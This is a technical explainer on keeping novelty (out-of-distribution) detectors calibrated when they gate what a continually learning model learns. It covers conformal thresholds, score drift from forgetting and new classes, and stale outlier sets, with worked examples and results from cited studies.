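# Keeping a novelty detector calibrated while the model it gates keeps learning

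## What does it mean for a novelty detector to be calibrated?

A novelty detector is a rule that scores how unfamiliar each input to a machine-learning model is, and flags the input as novel when the score crosses a threshold. Familiar inputs are those that the model's training so far covers, and all others are novel. Researchers also call these inputs "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The flag is usually meant to warn people not to rely on the model's answer. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise certain skin lesions may encounter a different skin condition once a clinic starts using it (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*).

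The detector becomes a gate when its flag decides whether the model learns from an input. *AI Autonomy* (2022) describes the goal as an agent that detects new things while it works and learns them on its own initiative, without engineers periodically retraining it offline. In a small working example, *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) attached a memory to a frozen image encoder, a pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and never changes. The memory stored an example only when the example's surprise score exceeded a threshold. Over a stream of 1,000 image classes, the gate halved the number of stored examples. Retention of the oldest classes was 84.2% with the gate and 83.7% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful from single runs.

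A novelty detector is calibrated when its actual error rate equals the rate its operator set the threshold to achieve. Calibration depends on the detector, the model and the stream of inputs, so a change in any of them can break it.

### Two kinds of error

*Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino et al., 2021) gives the example of a driving model that knows cars and pedestrians and then encounters bicycles. Suppose its camera delivers 1,000 images, 900 of cars or pedestrians and 100 of bicycles, and the detector scores each from 0 to 10 and flags anything above 6. If 45 of the 900 familiar images score above 6, the false-alarm rate is 45/900, or 5%. If 20 of the 100 bicycles score 6 or less, the miss rate is 20%. The base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are truly novel, is 10%. Raising the threshold to 7 would lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. If the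 operator chose 6 to get 5% false alarms, the detector is calibrated today. If the same threshold flags 300 of 900 familiar images next month, the false-alarm rate will be 33% and the detector will no longer be calibrated.

When a detector gates learning, its two kinds of error have different consequences. A false alarm wastes training on another car. A missed bicycle is classified as a car or a pedestrian, and the model doesn't learn from it, so the detector will probably miss the next bicycle too.

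After the detector correctly flags the bicycle, someone labels it, the model trains on it, and bicycles join the set of familiar things. Most of the evidence on this step comes from experiments in class-incremental learning. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) describe the setting in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. New classes arrive in successive batches, called tasks, and a single classifier must recognise every class seen so far without being told which task an image came from. Training only on the newest batch tends to overwrite what the model learned before. Many methods therefore keep a small store of past examples, called a replay buffer, and at each step minimise a weighted sum of the error on new data and the error on the buffer. Gupta and colleagues' benchmark splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks,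 with a buffer of 2,000 images out of 50,000.

In nearly all such experiments, the researchers decide in advance what the model will learn next. Aljundi and colleagues, for example, state that their new training data do not depend on what the detector flagged. The results are therefore good evidence of how learning affects a detector, but much weaker evidence of what happens when the detector also influences what the model learns.

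### Where the score comes from

The cheapest scores use a classifier's own outputs. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence, and low confidence can serve as a sign of unfamiliarity. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give a confidence of 0.9997, and so do logits of 5 and −3. The energy score keeps the absolute size that softmax throws away:

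E = −log(exp f₁ + exp f₂ + … ), with one term for each class's logit f.

E is about −10 for the first pair above and −5 for the second, and a higher energy means the input is less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on real images. A classifier for everyday objects and animals had nearly the same confidence on a familiar photograph (1.0) as on a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

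Other detectors score an image by its distance from the training data. Before the output layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features, which define a point in space. Images of one class tend to cluster, so distance from the nearest cluster is a natural score. The Mahalanobis detector stores the mean of each class and a covariance matrix, and measures distance relative to how widely the points spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour detector averages the distances to the k closest stored training points.

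For a language model, the score can be its average surprisal over a passage. The surprisal of a token (a word or a piece of one) is −log of the probability the model gave it based on the preceding text. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) uses this average as a gate, training the model only on passages that score above a threshold set from text the model already knows. With Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, 20 known passages scored about 1.25 and 40 unfamiliar ones about 2.2, so a threshold of 1.65 separated them cleanly. These scores mean that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 29% in the known passages and 11% in the unfamiliar ones, as geometric averages. Half of the 40 were plausible fabrications, and they scored as high as the genuine discoveries because the score measures unfamiliarity and carries no information about truth.

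### Setting the threshold

None of these scores comes with a scale that an operator can read. An energy of −7.11 says nothing about how often familiar images reach that value. Conformal calibration supplies the missing link by comparing each new score with the scores of known familiar examples. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, lay out the standard procedure:

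1. Set aside n familiar examples, the calibration set, and keep them out of training.
2. Score them with the trained model.
3. For each new input, compute the conformal p-value: p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as unfamiliar as the new one) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the input if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate.

With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the detector flags an input when at most four calibration examples look at least as unfamiliar, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. This puts the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. To recalibrate after the model has changed, the operator scores the calibration set again and uses the new fifth-highest score as the threshold.

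The argument for why this works assumes only exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If a new familiar input is exchangeable with the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Ties can only lower that chance. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model.

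Adding 1 to both counts includes the new input in its own comparison, so p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 18 calibration examples, a detector at α = 0.05 never flags anything, and an operator who wants a false alarm rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 examples.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong in a model that keeps learning. Networks usually score the examples they trained on as more familiar than new examples of the same classes. A threshold set from training examples is therefore too low, and the detector flags too many new examples of familiar classes as novel. Examples from the replay buffer, the obvious source of old familiar inputs, have the same problem because the model trains on the buffer at every step.

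The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the realised false-alarm rate when scores have no ties. It is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.05 that is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten give a true rate between roughly 2% and 9%. With 999 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. So an operator who set a threshold from 99 examples and then observes 7% false alarms has no reason yet to suspect that the model has drifted.

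An operator can get assurance about the one calibration set in hand by raising the p-values, as Bates and colleagues do, so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, for example 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer inputs and misses more novel ones.

The procedure uses no novel inputs, so it cannot control the miss rate. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee, with 5% false alarms and 95% misses. Real detectors do better, but how much better depends on the novel inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a confidence-based detector, on a classifier for ten kinds of object and animal, with the threshold set at 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of images from one unfamiliar collection of photographs and 50.9% of images of house numbers.

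### Ranking is a different skill

Most papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random novel input as less familiar than a random familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how a deployed detector will behave. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress that even a perfect AUROC shows only that at least one threshold gives no errors. It doesn't show where that threshold is or whether the operator's threshold is near it.

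Suppose that familiar inputs score between 0 and 1, novel ones score between 2 and 3, and the detector flags anything above 1.5. Every decision is correct. If further learning raises all the scores by 2, familiar inputs score between 2 and 3 and novel ones between 4 and 5. AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold now flags every input. If the scores had fallen by 2 instead, it would flag none. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC the same, but it can still make the old threshold wrong.

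Mouchon encountered a mild form of this. A second system in the same work used a novelty score to decide whether a model that answers questions about images should answer firmly, hedge or admit ignorance, with boundaries at 0.35 and 0.65. The encoder gave unrelated concepts a similarity of about 0.72, though one might expect a value near zero. As a result, a novel image scored only 0.39, which fell in the hedging band, and the model began to invent an answer. Mouchon then expressed each similarity relative to the typical similarity of unrelated concepts, after which known concepts scored about 0.14 and novel ones about 1.0. This linear rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but it corrected the decisions by putting the scores back on the scale the boundaries were set for.

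Many papers also report a figure at a fixed threshold, usually the "false positive rate" at 95% true positives, or FPR95. The name has two opposite meanings. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) counts novel inputs as the positives, so its false positives are familiar inputs flagged as novel. Liu and colleagues and *In or Out?* (2023) count familiar inputs as the positives, so their false positives are novel inputs that the detector lets through. In this second usage, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues report that energy lowered average FPR95 from 51% to 33% on one classifier, which means a third of the novel images still passed as familiar. Papers on conformal methods generally use "false positive" for a false alarm. Papers also differ on whether a high score means novel or familiar.

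### Four things that can move

A conformal threshold is correct when the operator sets it if the calibration set resembles the familiar inputs at that time, but four things can change afterwards.

The familiar inputs can change. When snow falls or carmakers release new designs, cars no longer look like those in the calibration set. Exchangeability then fails even though the model hasn't changed.

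The base rate of novel inputs can change without affecting either error rate, but this changes the mix of flagged inputs. If bicycles become rare enough, the same detector will produce a training set made up mostly of cars. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar, rather than the false-alarm rate.

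Those two changes affect any deployed detector. Two more occur when the model keeps learning, and if the detector gates that model, its flags help cause them.

The set of inputs that count as familiar changes as the model learns. According to *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), the point of learning a new object is that the system should not be surprised by the same kind of object again. Once the model has learned bicycles, flagging a bicycle becomes a false alarm, and a calibration set of cars and pedestrians no longer represents what the model has learned. Forgetting also makes the boundary between familiar and novel less clear. Aljundi and colleagues put test images that the model once classified correctly but now gets wrong into a third group, separate from familiar and novel, because it is unclear how a detector should treat them.

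The other is the scoring rule. The conformal argument compares scores from one fixed model, but carrying over a threshold means comparing the current model's scores with calibration scores from an earlier one. Distance scores can shift because training moves the features, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind need recalibrating after every task. Energy scores can shift because they depend on the absolute size of the logits, which the usual methods against forgetting don't hold fixed. In *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026), where higher scores mean more familiar, the average score of one group of familiar images dropped over five tasks from about 18 to 6, as low as the scores of novel images, which lie between 6 and 8.

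## How does learning shift the scores?

Learning can shift a detector's scores in three ways. The model's outputs for older classes shrink. New classes move into the parts of feature space that used to separate familiar inputs from novel ones. And the class statistics that some detectors store stop matching the model. These changes affect different detectors and don't all cause the same kind of error.

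### Outputs for older classes shrink

A class-incremental classifier starts with one logit for each class in the first task and gains more with every later task. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to a class's logit is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is that class's softmax probability. So training on an image of a new class raises that class's logit and lowers those of all the old classes. Images from the replay buffer have the opposite effect, but it fades as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The loss does not constrain the logits' absolute size.

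Suppose an image from the first task gets logits of 18 and 8 while the model knows two classes. After the model learns two more classes, the same image gets 6, −4, −5 and −5. The model's confidence in the right answer is above 0.9999 both times, so replay has almost nothing to correct, but the size of the energy has fallen from 18 to 6.

Images from older tasks score much lower than images from newer ones, even when the model classifies the older images as well as before. ElAraby and colleagues call this the confidence gap. They split CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, into five tasks of two classes each and trained models on them using five learning methods. After each task, they compared familiar test images with novel ones from six other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. They used negative energy as the score, so the detector flags any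 image below the threshold as novel.

The fall from 18 to 6 comes from one of the five methods, iCaRL, which combines a replay buffer with training the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs. AUROC for first-task images fell by 35 points over the five tasks, while accuracy on them stayed high. The scores of novel images hardly moved from their range of 6 to 8. The familiar scores dropped into that range, so the ranking failed as well as the threshold. If all the scores had dropped together, only the threshold would have been wrong.

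To see how this affects a carried-over threshold, suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, a figure chosen for illustration.

- After the first task, familiar images average 18. A threshold of 18 − 1.645 × 3, or about 13.1, gives 5% false alarms.
- After the fifth task, the same images average 6. The old threshold now flags about 99% of them.
- Refitting the threshold to these images puts it at about 1.1 and restores the 5%. But if novel images average 7, the detector now misses about 98% of them.

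The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 3, AUROC would have fallen by almost 60 points, well over the 35 that ElAraby and colleagues measured. In this simple model, a standard deviation of about 8.6 would produce a 35-point fall. The original threshold would then be about 3.9 and would end up flagging about 40% of first-task images, still eight times the intended rate.

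There is also a reason to be careful with the finding that accuracy stayed high. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, iCaRL classifies an image by the nearest class mean in feature space and doesn't use the logits. Its accuracy could therefore survive a decline in the logits that would hurt another method. The confidence gap does appear more widely, since ElAraby and colleagues show familiar energies sinking into the novel range with four learning methods. How much detection suffers varies a good deal, as their averages over the whole CIFAR-10 stream show:

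| Learning method | How it limits forgetting | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | replay and imitation of the old model | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| WA | rescales the output weights of new classes | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| BiC | fits a correction to the outputs of new classes | 77.5 | 67.2 |
| DER | replays images with their recorded outputs | 72.7 | 61.2 |
| LwF | imitation of the old model, no replay | 67.9 | 72.2 |

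iCaRL and WA are almost equally accurate, but 12 points of AUROC separate them. LwF has the lowest accuracy and the second-best detection. WA's result fits the diagnosis, because it directly corrects the imbalance between old and new outputs. BiC also corrects the outputs and does much less well.

Switching to softmax confidence, which ignores the absolute size of the logits, doesn't always help. It beat energy by about 8 points with DER but did worse than energy with iCaRL, WA and LwF.

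ElAraby and colleagues separated this effect from changes in the data by building an artificial problem with 16 well-separated clusters as classes and a novel cluster in the middle. A small network learned two classes at a time. By the end, the energy computed from the newest classes' logits was about 18 units higher than the energy computed from the first two classes'. The clusters never moved, so sequential training was enough to produce the gap. A correction that recentres each task's scores recovered up to 5 points of AUROC. This was a single run, and the network's hidden layer was presumably free to change.

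### A frozen backbone keeps the bias

Many recent systems avoid retraining most of the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) studies a pretrained image model whose weights stay frozen. Training changes only the classifier on top and a set of prompts, which are short lists of learned numbers fed into the model. The system stores no old images.

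They trained on all the tasks except the last and used the last task's images as novel. They then used each earlier task in turn as the familiar set, and detection was considerably worse for old tasks than for recent ones. So the bias against older classes can arise even when the backbone never changes, although the prompts can still change the features somewhat.

Their measure is FPR95, which for scores like theirs is normally the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. It implies a separate threshold for every task. An operator using a single threshold would see the same bias as extra false alarms on old classes. Udayangani and colleagues suggest estimating the threshold from the current task's data, or from a small held-out set where one exists. The first option looks risky because they found that the newest classes tend to get the highest scores, so a threshold fitted to those classes will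 flag too many images of the oldest.

Their results also show that protecting accuracy helps detection much less. They replaced the usual linear classifier with a Kolmogorov–Arnold classifier, whose learned response functions each cover a limited range of feature values, so that learning one class disturbs the others less. With 200 bird species in 20 tasks, final accuracy rose from 61.7% to 75.2%, but AUROC rose only from 79.6% to 81.9%. On a five-task set of drawings, sketches and other renditions of objects, accuracy rose by about a point and AUROC fell slightly.

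They then narrowed the response functions for older tasks only. With the birds split into five tasks, this lowered the miss rate from 59.7% to 52.1%, while narrowing all the functions equally lowered it only to 57.9%. This would be expected if the age of a class were the problem. With ten tasks, however, equal narrowing did better (68.5% against 70.6%), so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

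Novelty detection isn't always worse for older classes. Aljundi and colleagues trained a model on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, with a buffer of 25 images per class. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 78.4% for earlier classes and 70.5% for the newest. The experiment's design may explain the difference. They counted only images that the model still classified correctly, which excludes the old images most affected by later learning. They also normalised the output layer in these runs, which limits the imbalance between old and new outputs. They found that detection usually remained best for the very first classes, and suggest that this is because the model learned them without having to preserve earlier ones.

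### New classes fill the empty space

Distance scores don't use the logits, so the confidence gap doesn't affect them. They shift because new classes fill the empty space around the familiar ones. If the features stay fixed, adding examples of a new class can reduce the distance from an input to its nearest stored neighbour but never increase it. A bicycle that was far from every stored car and pedestrian may be quite close to a newly added motorcycle.

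ElAraby and colleagues call this manifold crowding. With iCaRL on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, the median distance from a novel image to its nearest familiar neighbour fell about 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59. A nearest-neighbour detector with any fixed threshold between those two values would flag more than half of the novel images after the first task and fewer than half after the fifth. Crowding therefore tends to cause missed novel images, whereas the confidence gap causes false alarms on old classes.

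ElAraby and colleagues attribute the fall to new classes occupying the space, not to old classes moving, because feature drift stayed low. They measured drift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two versions of a network arrange the same images. But CKA ignores a uniform change of scale. If the whole feature space shrank by a quarter, all distances would shrink by a quarter and CKA would stay the same. Some of the 28% fall could come from such shrinkage, which would also reduce the distances between familiar images.

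When ElAraby and colleagues forced artificial clusters to overlap, AUROC fell to about 50%, and recentring the scores recovered essentially nothing. This confirms that adjusting scores can't restore a separation that the features have lost. The experiment helps only a little here, though, because it doesn't show how often real classes overlap like this.

Other experiments are consistent with crowding. In Aljundi and colleagues' two-dimensional feature maps, future TinyImageNet classes lay between the clusters of classes the model already knew, while images from other datasets lay apart from those clusters. Udayangani and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour detector 1,000 stored images of bird species and got an AUROC of 57%, against 86% for softmax confidence on the same model. The backbone was frozen, so large feature shifts are unlikely to explain the detector's low AUROC. Bird species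 resemble one another closely from the start, and 1,000 images is a small reference set for up to 200 species.

### Stored class statistics go out of date

The Mahalanobis detector has a further weakness, because it relies on stored class means μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. It scores an image with features h by

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose learning a new task moves all of a class's features by a vector δ, while the stored μ and Σ stay the same. If the class's covariance doesn't change, the average d² for its own images rises from k, the number of features, to k + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With ten uncorrelated, normally distributed features, a threshold of 18.3 gives 5% false alarms at first. If each feature then moves by one standard deviation, the average d² doubles from 10 to 20, and the detector flags roughly half of the class's images. When a network has hundreds of features, small movements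 in each also add up.

Classes can end up far from their stored means even when CKA drift is low. CKA ignores rotations and changes of scale in the feature space, which can move the classes while keeping their arrangement relative to one another.

Both benchmarks that tested this detector kept its old statistics unchanged. Gupta and colleagues add the statistics of each new task without recomputing the earlier ones, because recomputing them would require the old training data. Aljundi and colleagues do the same and warn that the stored values may be out of date. In their sequence of eight different datasets, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC stayed high for the most recent dataset but went up and down for earlier ones. One would expect this pattern if the statistics were fresh for the newest classes and stale for the rest, although the degree of similarity between the datasets could also play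 a part.

Gupta and colleagues point to a possible exception in methods that mask off the weights important to earlier tasks so that later training can't overwrite them. Old features then stay where they were, and Mahalanobis distance has shown promise in such systems.

### A better learner isn't always a better base for detection

Choosing the learning method that forgets least may not preserve detection. ElAraby and colleagues compared learning methods on CIFAR-10. They defined the detection loss for a task as its AUROC just after the model learned it minus its AUROC at the end of the stream. Feature drift correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.88, p < 0.001), but its correlation with detection loss was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.37, p = 0.27).

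They conclude that different mechanisms drive the two losses, but the correlations alone aren't enough to show this. The p-values imply about eleven data points, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The table of five methods above is more direct evidence that accuracy and detection don't always rise and fall together.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much broader test, combining 15 learning methods with 14 detectors for 210 pairs. They also trained six of the learners with each of three modifications meant to help detection, and tested each modified learner with all 14 detectors, for another 252 pairs. The novel images came from CIFAR-100 classes that the model had not yet learned.

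Simple scores computed from the model's outputs did best with most learners: softmax confidence, the largest logit, energy, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Mahalanobis distance was substantially worse in almost every case. The exception was iCaRL, where it did 12% better than on a model trained on all the data at once. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because iCaRL trains around class means, and Mahalanobis distance is measured from class means. ElAraby and colleagues' results don't show the same advantage. On CIFAR-10, their Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 58.4% with iCaRL and 61.1% with BiC. The two groups used different novel images, so the advantage may be limited to novel classes that resemble the familiar ones.

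Pairing the best learner with the best detector didn't give the best combination. With ten tasks and softmax confidence as the score, BiC had the highest average accuracy of the incremental methods (62.0%) and an AUROC of 64.7%, while ER-ACE, a replay method, had a lower accuracy (57.2%) but a slightly higher AUROC (65.5%). The AUROC gap was larger between LwF and DynamicER, which adds new parts to the network for each task. LwF had an accuracy of 45.6% and an AUROC of 61.3%, while DynamicER had an accuracy of 59.6% and an AUROC of 58.3%.

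When the same classes were split into 20 tasks instead of 5, DynamicER's accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 58.1%, but its AUROC fell from 63.9% to 54.0%, which is close to chance. A model retrained each time on all the data so far stayed at about 74% regardless of the number of tasks. The loss therefore comes from learning the classes in steps, not from the classes being harder to tell apart in a longer sequence.

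LogitNorm, one of the training changes, is relevant to the confidence gap because it normalises the size of the logits during training. It raised the AUROC of plain replay from 64.8% to 68.5%, but it did not help iCaRL and it cut BiC's accuracy from 62.0% to 37.8%. Controlling the size of the logits evidently isn't enough in general, though a test with energy instead of softmax confidence would have been more informative about the gap itself.

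### Does forgetting look like novelty?

The experiments so far compare familiar inputs with novel ones. Aljundi and colleagues, who in 2021 were the first to study novelty detection in a continually learning model, also examined inputs the model had forgotten. After each stage, they compared forgotten images, which the model once classified correctly but now got wrong, with familiar images it still classified correctly and novel images from classes it had not yet been taught.

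They hoped forgotten images would score below familiar ones and above novel ones, so that a system could pick them out and relearn them. They tested this on TinyImageNet in ten stages and on the sequence of eight datasets, which runs from flowers to house numbers. For TinyImageNet, the model used a replay buffer of 25 images per class. For the eight datasets, it used MAS, which penalises changes to important weights, and had a separate output layer for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, at the last stage that still had novel classes.

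| Detector | TinyImageNet: familiar above forgotten | TinyImageNet: forgotten above novel | Eight datasets: familiar above forgotten | Eight datasets: forgotten above novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.3 | 51.4 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| ODIN | 71.3 | 54.3 | 73.5 | 99.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.8 | 52.4 | 45.2 | 5.7 |
| Autoencoder | 51.9 | 46.0 | 42.7 | 0.2 |

On TinyImageNet, forgetting does look like novelty. The two scores based on the model's outputs were clearly lower for forgotten images than for familiar ones, but no detector separated forgotten images from novel ones much better than chance. On the eight datasets, softmax confidence and ODIN separated familiar, forgotten and novel images well. Forgotten and novel images there can be as different as flowers and house numbers, while on TinyImageNet they can be as similar as dogs and cats.

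The very low figures in the last column mean that the ranking was reversed. The only novel images left at that stage were house numbers, and the model had just learned letters, which look similar. The Mahalanobis detector ranked house numbers as more familiar than forgotten images in about 94% of pairs. One stage earlier, when the novel images included letters, it had ranked forgotten images as more familiar than novel ones in 98% of pairs. The autoencoder, a separate network that models what familiar images look like, ranked most novel images as more familiar than forgotten ones from the second stage onwards. Aljundi and colleagues attribute its general decline to forgetting in the autoencoder.

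The lengths of the feature vectors help explain the TinyImageNet result. Without a bias term, a class's logit is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Short feature vectors therefore give small logits and low confidence. Aljundi and colleagues found that forgotten images had shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, and about the same length as novel images. They also found that familiar images had much longer vectors than novel ones after the first stage, but this difference later disappeared for most of the earlier classes. This looks like an early observation of the confidence gap.

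The gap between familiar and forgotten images may partly reflect ordinary mistakes. Forgotten images are misclassified by definition, while the familiar set contains only images the model classifies correctly. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even if they have never forgotten anything. A comparison with images the model had always got wrong would have helped, but the three sets leave those images out.

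The measured false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether forgotten images are included. With the replay buffer of 25 images per class, forgetting on TinyImageNet averaged about 25 percentage points. Suppose, then, that 250 of 1,000 images from old classes are forgotten, and the threshold is set to flag 5% of the other 750. If scores are normal with equal spreads, an AUROC of 74.3% means the detector also flags about 24% of the forgotten images. In total it flags about 98 of the 1,000, so the false-alarm rate on everything the model has been taught is close to 10%. An operator who measures only on correctly classified images will still report 5%.

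When the detector gates learning, some of those extra false alarms are useful because they give the model another chance to learn what it has forgotten. Making the detector less sensitive to bring the false alarm rate back to 5% would remove some of those chances. The detector would also miss more novel images, since novel and forgotten images have almost the same scores on TinyImageNet.

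## Why does a threshold tuned on a fixed set of outliers stop working?

A threshold chosen using sample outliers could go out of date even if the detector's scores never changed. The outliers represent everything the model hasn't learned, and the model may eventually learn some of them.

### Two ways to set a threshold

The conformal procedure sets the threshold at a quantile of calibration scores computed from familiar data alone. This assumes that future familiar inputs will resemble the calibration set but requires no assumptions about novel ones.

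The alternative is to collect sample outliers and choose the threshold that best separates them from familiar inputs. "Best" can mean the lowest sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, or the point where the two rates are equal. The operator can then estimate the miss rate, but only by assuming that future novel inputs will score like the sample outliers.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the two approaches on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For the second approach, they used CIFAR-100 as the sample outliers and chose the threshold where the two error rates were equal. They tested both thresholds on three other image collections, using ODIN and SNGP, which relies on distances between features. All figures are percentages.

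| Detector | Threshold set from | False alarms | Missed: TinyImageNet | Missed: LSUN scenes | Missed: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | familiar images | 5.0 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 50.9 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 outliers | 19.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| SNGP | familiar images | 5.0 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 outliers | 16.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

CIFAR-100 looks a lot like CIFAR-10, so a threshold tuned on it misses few outliers in other datasets but raises three or four times as many false alarms. Tuning on easier outliers would have had the opposite effect. If Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had tuned ODIN on TinyImageNet instead, the equal-error point would have given 4.7% false alarms rather than 19.6%, but the detector would have missed at least half of the house numbers.

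Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested more broadly whether a detector tuned on one set of outliers works on others. They fitted each detector to one familiar dataset and one outlier dataset, then measured how accurately it told familiar images from those in a third, unseen dataset. They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets, always with equal numbers of familiar and novel images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A network trained directly to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its accuracy averaged only 68% when the novel images came from the third.

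The methods with the most freedom to fit the sample outliers tended to have the most inflated accuracy estimates. A single threshold has less freedom than a whole network, so its estimate should be less inflated. But operators usually tune more than the threshold. ODIN, for example, also has a temperature and a perturbation size to set.

### How an outlier set ages

Suppose an operator keeps 10 outlier classes with 100 images each. At the current threshold, the detector flags 5% of familiar images and misses 100 of the 1,000 outliers (10%). The model then learns three of these classes. Suppose it learns them perfectly, so that the detector treats them like any other familiar classes and still misses 10% of the other seven.

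If the operator keeps labelling all ten classes as novel, the measured miss rate rises to 35.5%, although the true rate is still 10%. The detector correctly passes 285 of the 300 images from the learned classes, but the operator counts those 285 as misses. Together with the 70 real misses, that makes 355 out of 1,000.

An operator who responds by retuning the threshold can make the gate much worse. To bring the measured miss rate back to 10%, the detector can pass only 100 of the 1,000 images, so it must flag at least 200 of the 300 that the model has just learned to recognise. If those classes score like other familiar ones, the false-alarm rate rises to at least 67%. The model would then train mostly on things it already knows.

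Other tuning rules are less sensitive. The table assumes that familiar and novel scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, placed to match the example.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Correct labels: false alarms / misses | Outdated labels: false alarms / true misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate of 10% | 5% / 10% | 67% / under 0.1% |
| Equal false-alarm and miss rates | 7% / 7% | 24% / 1.3% |
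| Lowest sum of the two rates | 7% / 7% | 7% / 7% |

The last rule still works because the mislabelled images don't change which threshold minimises the sum. If F is the false-alarm rate and M the true miss rate, the measured miss rate is 0.3(1 − F) + 0.7M, and the measured sum is 0.3 + 0.7(F + M), which is smallest when F + M is smallest. The operator would choose the right threshold but believe that it misses 33% of novel images. This holds exactly only if the learned classes score just like the older ones, and recently learned classes often score as more familiar.

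Removing the three classes from the outlier set corrects the labels but can make the detector look better than it is. People are more likely to teach a driving model about motorcycles than about handwritten digits, so the classes removed will often be the ones most like what the model already knows. Suppose the detector had missed 24% of the images in those three classes and 4% in the other seven, which also averages 10%. Removing the three lowers the measured miss rate to 4%, although the detector hasn't changed. A threshold tuned on the seven distant classes will then be too lenient for the next new class that resembles what the model knows.

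The remaining classes are sometimes hard ones, like the house numbers left at the end of Aljundi and colleagues' eight-dataset sequence. New classes can also fall close to an outlier that used to stand apart. The measured miss rate can therefore rise or fall as the outlier set shrinks, so it is a poor guide to whether the detector has changed.

A third problem is that each time the operator retunes against the same images, the settings can fit the peculiarities of those images a little more closely. Shafaei and colleagues fitted each detector only once, but their results show how large this effect can be for a flexible detector. I expect repeatedly adjusting one threshold to do less harm than repeatedly choosing among whole detectors.

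Even careful experiments use fixed outliers to tune detectors. Aljundi and colleagues tuned all their detectors on CIFAR-10, including those for models that learned TinyImageNet in ten stages. Both datasets contain cats and dogs, so some of the tuning outliers show things the model is taught during those stages.

### What counts as novel in a test

Benchmarks for continually learning models define novel inputs as either those from classes the model will learn later or those from classes it never learns.

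Aljundi and colleagues use the first definition and count every class not yet taught as novel. On TinyImageNet, this leaves 180 novel classes after the first stage and 20 after the ninth. A change in the detector's measured performance can therefore come from the model, the shrinking set of novel classes, or both. Udayangani and colleagues count only the next task's classes as novel and test the detector just before the model learns them. This keeps the number of novel classes constant, but the classes change with each task. They average over several random task orders, which reduces the influence of any one unusually easy or hard task.

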